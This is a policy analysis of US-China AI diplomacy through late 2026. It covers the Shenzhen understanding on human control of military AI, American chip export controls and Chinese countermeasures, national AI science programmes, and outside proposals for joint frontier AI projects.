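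Bessent's speech was as much about rivalry as about cooperation. "We should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China," he said. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue comes "without a commitment to slow AI development", and Bessent had not hinted at one.

### What each side says about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two held hands and hugged briefly, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier.

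Bessent revealed the main result on AI in a CNBC interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's major achievements.

China has not confirmed it in those terms. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions. It presents the line as Xi's own view, though it records a joint agreement on an action plan for "strategic stability". Trump's remarks, as Xinhua reports them, concern the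 relationship in general and Taiwan.

The two accounts are compatible. Human control over all AI would include human control over military AI, and China's ambassador had told the Security Council in September that people should make the final decisions. Beijing probably doesn't object to what Bessent described. But "human control" has been in China's standard wording since 2023, so its appearance in the Shenzhen readout doesn't suggest that Xi accepted anything new.

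Bessent's own wording also varied. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that nobody should launch major operations without a human being involved. A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck on its own would break the first rule but might well satisfy the other two. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is involved in each decision but has little influence over any of them.

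By late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding covers far more than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but it is much less well documented. Biden's and Xi's governments published matching wording after Lima, whereas the evidence from Shenzhen is an American cabinet member's recollection on television and a Chinese sentence about AI in general. The understanding also seems at odds with Washington's 2025 votes against UN resolutions on military AI, though the administration had objected there to centralized control by an international body, which a promise between two presidents does not create.

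BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It adds that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without specifically defining it. The phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview. Unless one of the governments confirms the wider agreement, it is safer to treat the phrase as a loose description of the discussion of human control.

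In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models, which he said attackers were using. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the military understanding, because keeping a person involved had "nothing to do with competition".

He is right that the two can coexist, because a country can race to build the better model and still refuse to let it start a war. More ambitious agreements would be harder if, as his remark implies, the lead itself is the defence. Washington might then accept a limit that froze both countries' models where they stand, but not one that let China catch up, and joint development would give up the lead entirely. The American official in charge of talking to China about AI risk therefore holds a view of security that is hard to reconcile with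 sharing the technology.

### The missing November exchange

It is doubtful whether the exchange both governments had promised for November took place. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first be held and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, Beijing Daily reported. Her answer suggests that the Foreign Ministry, which had led the Geneva talks, was no longer in charge.

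On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that it was still due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had taken place, and neither had published a list of participants or a readout.

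There are innocent explanations. The Straits Times reported that Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and he travelled to China for it. Bessent may have discussed AI there with He Lifeng, as he did in New York, and the two governments could count that conversation, or the one between the presidents, as the promised exchange. The officials may also have run out of time. But the Chinese negotiator quoted in October had expected work on specific issues, and no definition, threshold or contact point has come out of the Shenzhen meeting. If a working meeting took place, its results are not public.

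Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. According to AsiaOne, decisions on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce have been left for that meeting. Neither government has announced that AI will be on the agenda. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

### Do these steps lead to limits, or replace them?

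Supporters of the current approach think small agreements make larger ones possible. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the two countries' 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such forums going if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both get something practical out of it. They also want the two governments to set up lines of communication before a crisis, because they can't do so during one.

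Several Chinese experts reach a similar conclusion, though they expect less to be possible. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and instead suggests technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises on AI scenarios, talks about terminology and risk frameworks, and a way to report incidents. Teng, an expert quoted by China Daily, calls cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession, and compares it to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely.

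These steps could plausibly lead to limits. To run an incident channel well, the two governments would need to agree on what a serious loss of control looks like, and a ban on releasing systems that behave that way would need almost the same definition. Testers who had compared methods for a few years would also be better able to judge whether the other side was keeping to a ban.

In an article in Caixin, Abiri welcomes the channel as a good first step but urges faster progress, because notification begins to work only after something has gone wrong. An alert that a model has escaped is useful, but much less so if the model cannot be recalled. Abiri argues that the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and that an idea that has become official US policy stands in the way.

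A more suspicious critic could add that talks let both governments look responsible while giving up little, and that a hotline may make a race feel safer and so easier to continue. The Cold War fits this view as well as it fits Teng's. Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within weeks of setting up their hotline in 1963. But they did not limit their missiles until 1972, and their combined stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

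One weakness in the claim that the dialogue replaced limits on frontier AI is that neither government has been negotiating such limits. Before the two sides met in New York, Trump was already rejecting global governance and China was proposing frameworks without inspections. Without the dialogue, there would most likely be no agreement at all.

The optimists' problem is that the steps have not yet built on each other. Geneva did not lead to a second round. The Lima sentence has no published follow-up on how either side keeps people in control. In 2026 the two governments started again with different officials, and the details they left for November are still missing. Beijing suspended the 1998 maritime arrangement for a time after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022, but a maritime forum can survive such interruptions because ships change slowly. Frontier models change within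 months, so a two-year break does much more damage. The best early evidence that the optimists are right would be routine details, such as a published definition of a reportable incident and the name of an office on each side that must answer the other's calls.

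## Do their actions on chips and national programmes match their words?

The United States has been more flexible on chips than its speeches about dominance suggest. Since 2025 it has twice agreed to sell China chips that it had withheld. China speaks of openness and condemns export restrictions, but it has discouraged its own companies from buying those chips and has restricted exports of minerals that other countries need. These decisions are better evidence than speeches because a blocked sale costs Nvidia revenue and a lack of chips sets a Chinese laboratory back by months. The two governments' national AI programmes serve mainly domestic aims, though Japan has joined the American one.

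### American chip controls since 2022

| Date | What Washington did | What China could still get | Official purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences, normally refused, for top AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools | Chips with slower links to each other | Security |
| October 2023 | Closed that gap and covered Chinese companies' branches in most of the world | Weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20 | Security |
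| January 2025 | Set up worldwide licensing for chips and some model weights (the diffusion rule) | Nothing new | Security and the American lead |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Only much weaker chips | Security |
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the diffusion rule | Computing power rented abroad | The lead |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 for 15% of the revenue | The H20 | The lead and revenue |
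| December 2025–January 2026 | Agreed to consider licences for the stronger H200, with 25% going to the government | The H200, in limited numbers | The lead and revenue |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | H200s under licence, and small amounts of rented computing | Security |

Three weeks before the first rule, Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department gave narrower reasons, saying that China used these chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people.

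The 2022 rule covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data with other chips fast. Nvidia made versions with slower data exchange and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. In 2023 Washington stopped considering exchange speed, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly but reads its memory quickly, which suits it better to running a frontier model than to training one.

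### The diffusion rule

The US Commerce Department issued the diffusion rule a week before Biden left office, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule put every country into one of three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained barred from buying them. The rest, including India and Switzerland, were each limited to roughly 50,000 top chips over three years, although trusted data centre companies could apply for more.

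The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used for domestic reporting, but not open-weight models. Developers could export the covered weights to the 18 allied countries without a licence but needed one for most others.

The control on weights also limited cloud services. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed some cloud services for Chinese AI developers would lead to an illegal export of weights. If a Chinese company rented American chips in Malaysia, trained a very large model and took the weights back to China, the cloud provider could be liable.

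The official aim, according to the Federal Register notice, was the "responsible diffusion" of AI. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a second aim of keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. Commerce called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and complained that it had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", Kharon reported. The department published guidance the same day on preventing smuggling and on the legal risks of using China's own advanced chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

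No other American text has ranked the world's countries by how much frontier technology they could hold. Even the 18 allies would only have been allowed to buy and host it, and would have had no say in what American companies trained.

### Selling China older chips

In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China because China might use it in a supercomputer. By July the administration had changed its mind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China would get only America's fourth-best chip, and that selling enough of them would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales. Sixteen months after Lutnick's remarks, two House committee chairs accused China of using open models to make American companies dependent on Chinese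 technology.

Trump announced H200 sales in December 2025 and said that Xi had responded positively. On the Commerce Department's scale, the H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. A rule of 15 January 2026, in the Federal Register (2026), changed the department's policy on these exports from presumed refusal to a decision case by case. Its stated purpose was to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The seller had to show that:

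- American customers would not wait longer for their own chips;
- shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of those to American users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips;
- the buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely.

The cap of one half preserves an American lead while allowing sales. The rule also treated Chinese companies differently at home and abroad. A company applying for H200s to use in Shanghai had some chance of approval, but an application for its data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal.

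By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the sellers had requested. The figures come from a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approvals amounted to roughly half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, and the Pentagon has identified both as having ties to the Chinese military. Those approvals are hard to reconcile with a policy of denying China military uses of AI.

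The chips had been licensed but were still not shipping in mid-September, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In November Nvidia said that its shipments under the programme had been limited and that it had stopped them.

### The rule of November 2026

The diffusion rule's withdrawal had left Chinese companies free to rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department promised a replacement in May 2025 but took 18 months to produce one. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

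The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points on the Commerce Department's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for the 100,000-chip cluster, 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is therefore far below what frontier training needs, and operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over linked data centres.

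Sellers also need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt. The licence rules also exempt systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

The same rule formally deleted most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. No American export rule now seems to specifically control the weights of closed frontier models. With its order to Anthropic in June, Commerce had shown that it could cut foreigners off from such models anyway.

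Commerce issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, had earlier referred questions about chip approvals to Commerce, but his department then helped write the chip rules.

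The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it broke with common understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The day after the summit, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed.

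### China's own chip policy and export controls

Beijing has long demanded the right to buy American chips, but it hesitated when Washington offered them. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after the H20 reversal, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then urged companies to avoid it. In September, according to the Financial Times, they told large firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, it reported that customs officers had told agents that month that H200s were not permitted.

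The official reason was security, and American lawmakers had proposed putting location tracking into exported chips. Industrial policy explains the pattern at least as well. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers need customers, and a company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to accept a weaker chip and unfamiliar software. In May 2024 China set up the third phase of its main semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

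The five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes this a long-term policy. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies, and endorse the "AI+" campaign. Their passage on governance, written for a national plan, lists nearly the same domestic tools that Xi named at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where foreign diplomats heard them as an international position.

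China has also used export controls of its own, usually within days of a foreign restriction.

| Date | Chinese measure | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | Three days earlier, the Netherlands had limited sales of chipmaking machines |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | One day earlier, Washington had tightened its chip controls |
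| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them | Two days earlier, Trump had announced tariffs on most of the world |
| October 2025 | Licences for foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths | Ten days earlier, Washington had extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies |

Each time, Beijing said it was acting to protect national security and meet its non-proliferation obligations. The timing suggests that it was retaliating and wanted to show that it could cause economic harm too. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines nearly all of some of them, so its export limits can leave a motor factory in Germany short of magnets within weeks.

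China's October 2025 rare earth export controls are the hardest of its actions to reconcile with its words. A company outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to sell a product to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the product's value. Beijing would have judged requests involving the most advanced chips, or AI with possible military uses, case by case. The controls copied the "long-arm jurisdiction" that China condemns in American rules. Two years earlier, its Global AI Governance Initiative had objected to coercive measures that disrupt AI supply chains. China suspended the controls in November 2025 in a deal with Trump. In October 2026 Beijing drafted controls on AI technology, which reflect the same change from opposing export controls to using them.

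China's complaint about chips is still sincere in one respect, because a government can want both the right to buy a foreign product and the ability to do without it. But when Chinese laboratories could have had more American compute, their government preferred that they depend on it less. The record therefore does not support the view that Beijing wants a common pool of computing power and that only American controls prevent it.

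### The Genesis Mission

Trump created the American government's largest programme of AI for science by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), says America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The programme is less like a state laboratory for frontier AI than the comparison suggests. The order directed the Energy Department to build a platform connecting its supercomputers, secure cloud services, robotic laboratories and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working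 on one of them. The programme aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

Several agencies are contributing to the Genesis Mission, a US programme to boost science with AI (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The first year's cohort has 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). So the state supplies data, laboratories and some compute, while the companies still own the leading general-purpose models.

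In the order's only sentence on foreign participation, the president directs his science adviser to identify opportunities for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate". Outside partners of any nationality must pass strict vetting and comply with rules on secrecy, privacy and export control. The order does not name or exclude China, but a Chinese institute would have to pass this vetting to join a programme whose declared purpose is to win a race in which China is the main competitor.

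Japan became the first international partner in June 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* sets out a plan for each country to invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from American and Japanese laboratories will work on subjects including fusion, quantum science and biotechnology. The teams will have access to the Energy Department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

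In this arrangement, two governments share compute and contribute equally, which goes further than anything in the AI exports programme. But the announcement is narrow. It concerns scientific projects and does not provide for a common frontier model, terms for holding weights or a Japanese vote on the direction of Genesis. In September 2026 Britain and the United States also prepared agreements to combine expertise in AI, computing and fusion, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026).

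### China's nearest equivalents

China has no single programme like Genesis. Science is the first of six fields in the State Council's "AI+" guidelines of August 2025, which encourage researchers to use large scientific models and upgrade their laboratories with AI. The guidelines also aim for more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Besides the semiconductor fund, the state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. It also supports research centres such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and has been linking data centres into a national computing network.

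The sixth field in the guidelines is global cooperation, where the State Council repeats the promises China makes to the Global South in its proposals abroad. No foreign government is known to hold a share in the Chinese funds or to have joined a Chinese programme on terms like Japan's. Foreigners can download the Shanghai laboratory's open models, as they can GLM-5.3, but downloading a model gives them no part in the programme.

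In practice, neither country's programme is open to the other, and both governments have agreed in writing to something close to that. In December 2024 they renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation for five years but limited it to basic research. According to the State Department, the renewed agreement does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. China accepted that limit the same year it asked the UN General Assembly for more international cooperation on AI.

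### Do the controls show that Washington will never share?

Much of the evidence suggests that the United States is trying to stay ahead of China in AI. The Biden and Trump administrations both kept the best chips from China, though they disagreed about nearly everything else in AI policy. US officials have said since 2022 that they want a lead, which by definition they cannot share with China. In November 2025 Trump said that nobody but the United States would have Nvidia's most advanced chips. The cap in the H200 rule and the threshold for foreign data centres are both meant to keep Chinese laboratories short of compute even if some trade continues.

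These decisions don't show that the two governments would never share technology, because they made them when no agreement limited what either could build. A state that expects its rival to use every chip to catch up has good reason to refuse, even if it would share under inspection. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union through a joint list of banned exports. In the same period, Washington and Moscow agreed to limits on missiles, and in 1975 their astronauts docked two spacecraft in orbit using a shared docking mechanism, though neither country gave the other its best rockets.

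Chip controls could even help enforce an agreement. A country that stopped complying with a limit on frontier AI would still need new chips, and cutting off the supply is one of the few penalties that would work quickly. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). An inspector would want this information about both countries, but Washington is collecting it only about China and for competitive reasons, so the requirement does not show that the administration has an agreement in mind.

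A fair conclusion is that the controls show unwillingness to share under present conditions. They say little about an arrangement that nobody has offered.

### Could a deal trade the controls away?

Biden's officials refused to negotiate over the export controls. In Beijing in August 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo rejected a Chinese request to relax them and said that the United States did not negotiate on national security. Trump's officials have since negotiated over the controls several times.

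In May 2025, during a dispute over rare earths, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the two sides agreed in London that rare earth shipments would resume. Lutnick then said that the administration had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets", and Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip. In November 2025 Washington suspended for a year its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended its October controls on rare earths.

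US restraint has been part of the bargaining too. Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but Commerce had not. Asked about the quarrel, Trump said one side wanted "to be friendly with China" and the other "a blowup", and called both views acceptable. He evidently regards export controls as adjustable.

The United States has only ever offered older chips, though. Before meeting Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they might discuss Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time, but afterwards he said they had not. Beijing is also reluctant to buy older chips, so Washington can get less in exchange for them. Congress may limit the president's room to bargain, since pending Senate bills would let it review licences for advanced AI chips and would compel allies to match American controls on Chinese chipmakers.

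In return, Washington got magnets, a share of Nvidia's revenue and a calmer trade relationship. It is not known to have offered chips in exchange for a Chinese commitment on AI, such as notice of large training runs or access for foreign testers, and Beijing has not publicly offered such a deal either. Washington has therefore used the controls to bargain over trade, but it is only a guess that they would serve the same purpose in talks about frontier AI.

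Both governments will soon have a chance to bargain over chip controls. Ng reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the Commerce Department is taking public comments on the November rule until 19 January. Washington could relax the threshold for foreign data centres in return for a longer truce. It could also ask Beijing for something on AI, which would be new.

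## Has either government proposed building frontier AI jointly?

Neither government appears to have publicly offered to build frontier AI with the other. President Trump has come closest to addressing the idea, and he rejected it. On 26 September 2026, two days after receiving Xi at the White House, he told reporters that he "would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026). Chinese officials have called for the two countries to work together on AI's "development" but have not described a joint project. Researchers outside government have designed several such projects, but no government seems to have adopted one. A private offer is possible, though nothing in either side's accounts of the three Trump–Xi meetings in 2026 suggests one.

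### Trump's refusal

Trump gave his reason in the same exchange with reporters: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He did not define "integrate", and neither of the two main news reports mentions a Chinese offer he might have been refusing.

The reports also disagree about the context of Trump's remark, "What they want to do is stop our progress." Reuters places it straight after his mention of a "big talk" with Xi, which suggests that "they" were the Chinese. An Al Jazeera report, reposted as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), places it in a complaint about people who want to "put on brakes", which suggests he meant his critics at home. If Al Jazeera is right, the remark is not evidence of what Xi had asked for. On either account, a shared frontier project would be the fullest form of what Trump said he did not want.

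Three days later, Trump went further, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He said he did not want to work with Xi even on governing AI, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. His government had just agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI's risks. After the Shenzhen summit, he reportedly changed his mind about rules. A short item, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), reports that he said both leaders wanted to cooperate on them. No report from Shenzhen has him withdrawing his remark about integration.

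In May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a related argument about selling chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". His objection would apply more strongly to a joint project, because the partner would also learn the training methods.

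Trump refuses because he believes America is ahead, which leaves open what he or a successor would do if the two countries were level. Beijing could refuse for the same reason if China took the lead.

### What China has said

Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that developing AI "should not be a solo performance by any single country", according to Associated Press' *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reported that the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun had called in May for joint work on AI's "development and governance". People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, then called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, in a commentary that Tian (2026) describes in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*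 as one of Beijing's clearest statements of how AI fits into the relationship.

None of these statements mentions a site, a budget, an institution or a model. They are consistent with a joint laboratory, but also with much more limited cooperation. In Chinese policy texts, "development" usually means the growth of an industry and the spread of its products, so Guo's wish would be fulfilled if each country built its own models and Washington lifted its chip controls.

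Chinese scholars who favour cooperation also ask for less than joint development. Scholars at Fudan University see promising long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States, by which they mean continued dialogue and a shared understanding of "bottom lines". Experts quoted in China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) want Washington to be more open and to lead international cooperation on AI security and risk prevention.

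The Fudan article also suggests why Beijing might hesitate if offered a joint project. It argues that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains that it regards as unstable or insecure. That argument concerns Nvidia's H200, which had raised Chinese fears of tampering because it passed through American testing. A shared data centre full of American chips would raise the same fears, especially if Washington could switch it off.

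### Cooperation that resembles pooling

In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative that calls on organizations worldwide to pool their capabilities for evaluating AI models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Participants would share tests and benchmarks rather than develop models together. A company could contribute a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens without showing anyone its weights. Unofficial work is even further from joint development. CISS, the Tsinghua institute, says that it and its American partners have produced three reports on AI terminology.

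**Computing for developing countries.** At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation that includes "intelligent computing" among its eight areas. If Laos received time on a Chinese data centre under such a plan, it would gain compute but no say over what Chinese laboratories train. Demand for this kind of help is high. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other participants put safety first.

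**Projects among allies.** In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). They pledged to give researchers more access to AI tools, scientific data, computing and laboratories. The endorsers include Japan, Germany, Britain and Indonesia, which also belongs to China's WAICO. But each government would mostly reform its own research system, and the declaration, as IANS describes it, does not provide for a shared AI model. Japan's part in the Genesis Mission involves more sharing, but only for scientific projects.

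Even close allies would have trouble getting the Trump administration to agree to a co-owned frontier model. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that "American AI" now means AI that runs on chips and models under US control, and no longer includes AI from allies who accept commitments to join the American sphere. It quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who wants American models on American hardware to process as much of the world's AI work as possible, a goal that allies help with by being customers.

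### Outside designs for a joint project

The most detailed plan is Forethought's, which the philosopher William MacAskill calls "Intelsat for AGI". Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that matter to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to train them. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that refused to stop.

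| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, which could include China | 23% |

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the US would not agree to include it. He would encourage China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the group partly to make that easier. The terms would not attract China. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the founders hold 67% of the equity, so together they could pass any decision over China's objection, even if China bought the entire 23% on offer. China would also hold no part of the encrypted weights, which would be divided among the founders only.

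He expects Washington to join because partners would share the cost, supply talent and secure its chips. Partners could also apply pressure, for instance by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines. He admits that such threats look far-fetched today but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. In a footnote, he says he has grown more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

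Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and open to its allies. Belfield leaves the voting rule open. Options include one vote per state or the World Bank's system, which gives each member some basic votes and more according to what it pays in. China would be outside the partnership, but Belfield thinks it could still benefit. Governments that start a big training run together have to tell each other when it begins, how long it lasts and how much compute it needs, and those records could later reassure a rival. A purely national project could hide a run more easily.

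Nick Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a model in which private companies build AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, under rules set by a government. The companies would keep the compute and the weights, and foreign investors would get income and voting rights. Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect" but more practical than a joint project modeled on CERN or Intelsat if AGI arrives soon. A Chinese state fund would probably find it the hardest of the three models to use, since American officials already screen foreign investments for access to sensitive AI technology.

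None of these plans treats China as an equal. The outside proposal that does, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a plan to stop building. It would make the United States and China the first members of the executive council that runs the agreement. Equality is easier to arrange in a plan like this because neither side has to hand over anything valuable.

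No government seems to have responded publicly to any of these plans. Trump's remark about integration comes closest to a reply, but it was about China. The administration's general positions suggest it would also dislike an allied version, since in NSPM-11 it objects to outsiders being able to disable an AI system that American forces use.

### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund the opposite of a joint project, a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability" (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies top priority.

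Party leaders in Congress appoint the commission's 12 members. It holds hearings and writes an annual report, but it cannot fund such a programme or instruct an agency. Congress can ignore its advice, and does not appear to have created the programme. A year later Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but Genesis is a programme to use AI for science. The administration adopted the commission's language of a race but left developing frontier AI to industry.

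At least one commissioner has since gained influence. Jacob Helberg, who publicly backed the recommendation, now runs Pax Silica at the State Department. His position is some evidence of the outlook of the people who manage America's AI partnerships, though Pax Silica is about supply chains.

If a national project gave the US government ownership of the weights, the government could pool them without asking a company's permission. But it would have built the project to beat China, so officials would have strong reason to guard the result. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for pooling, even among allies. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada mainly gave research and some scientists to an American project. In 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain.

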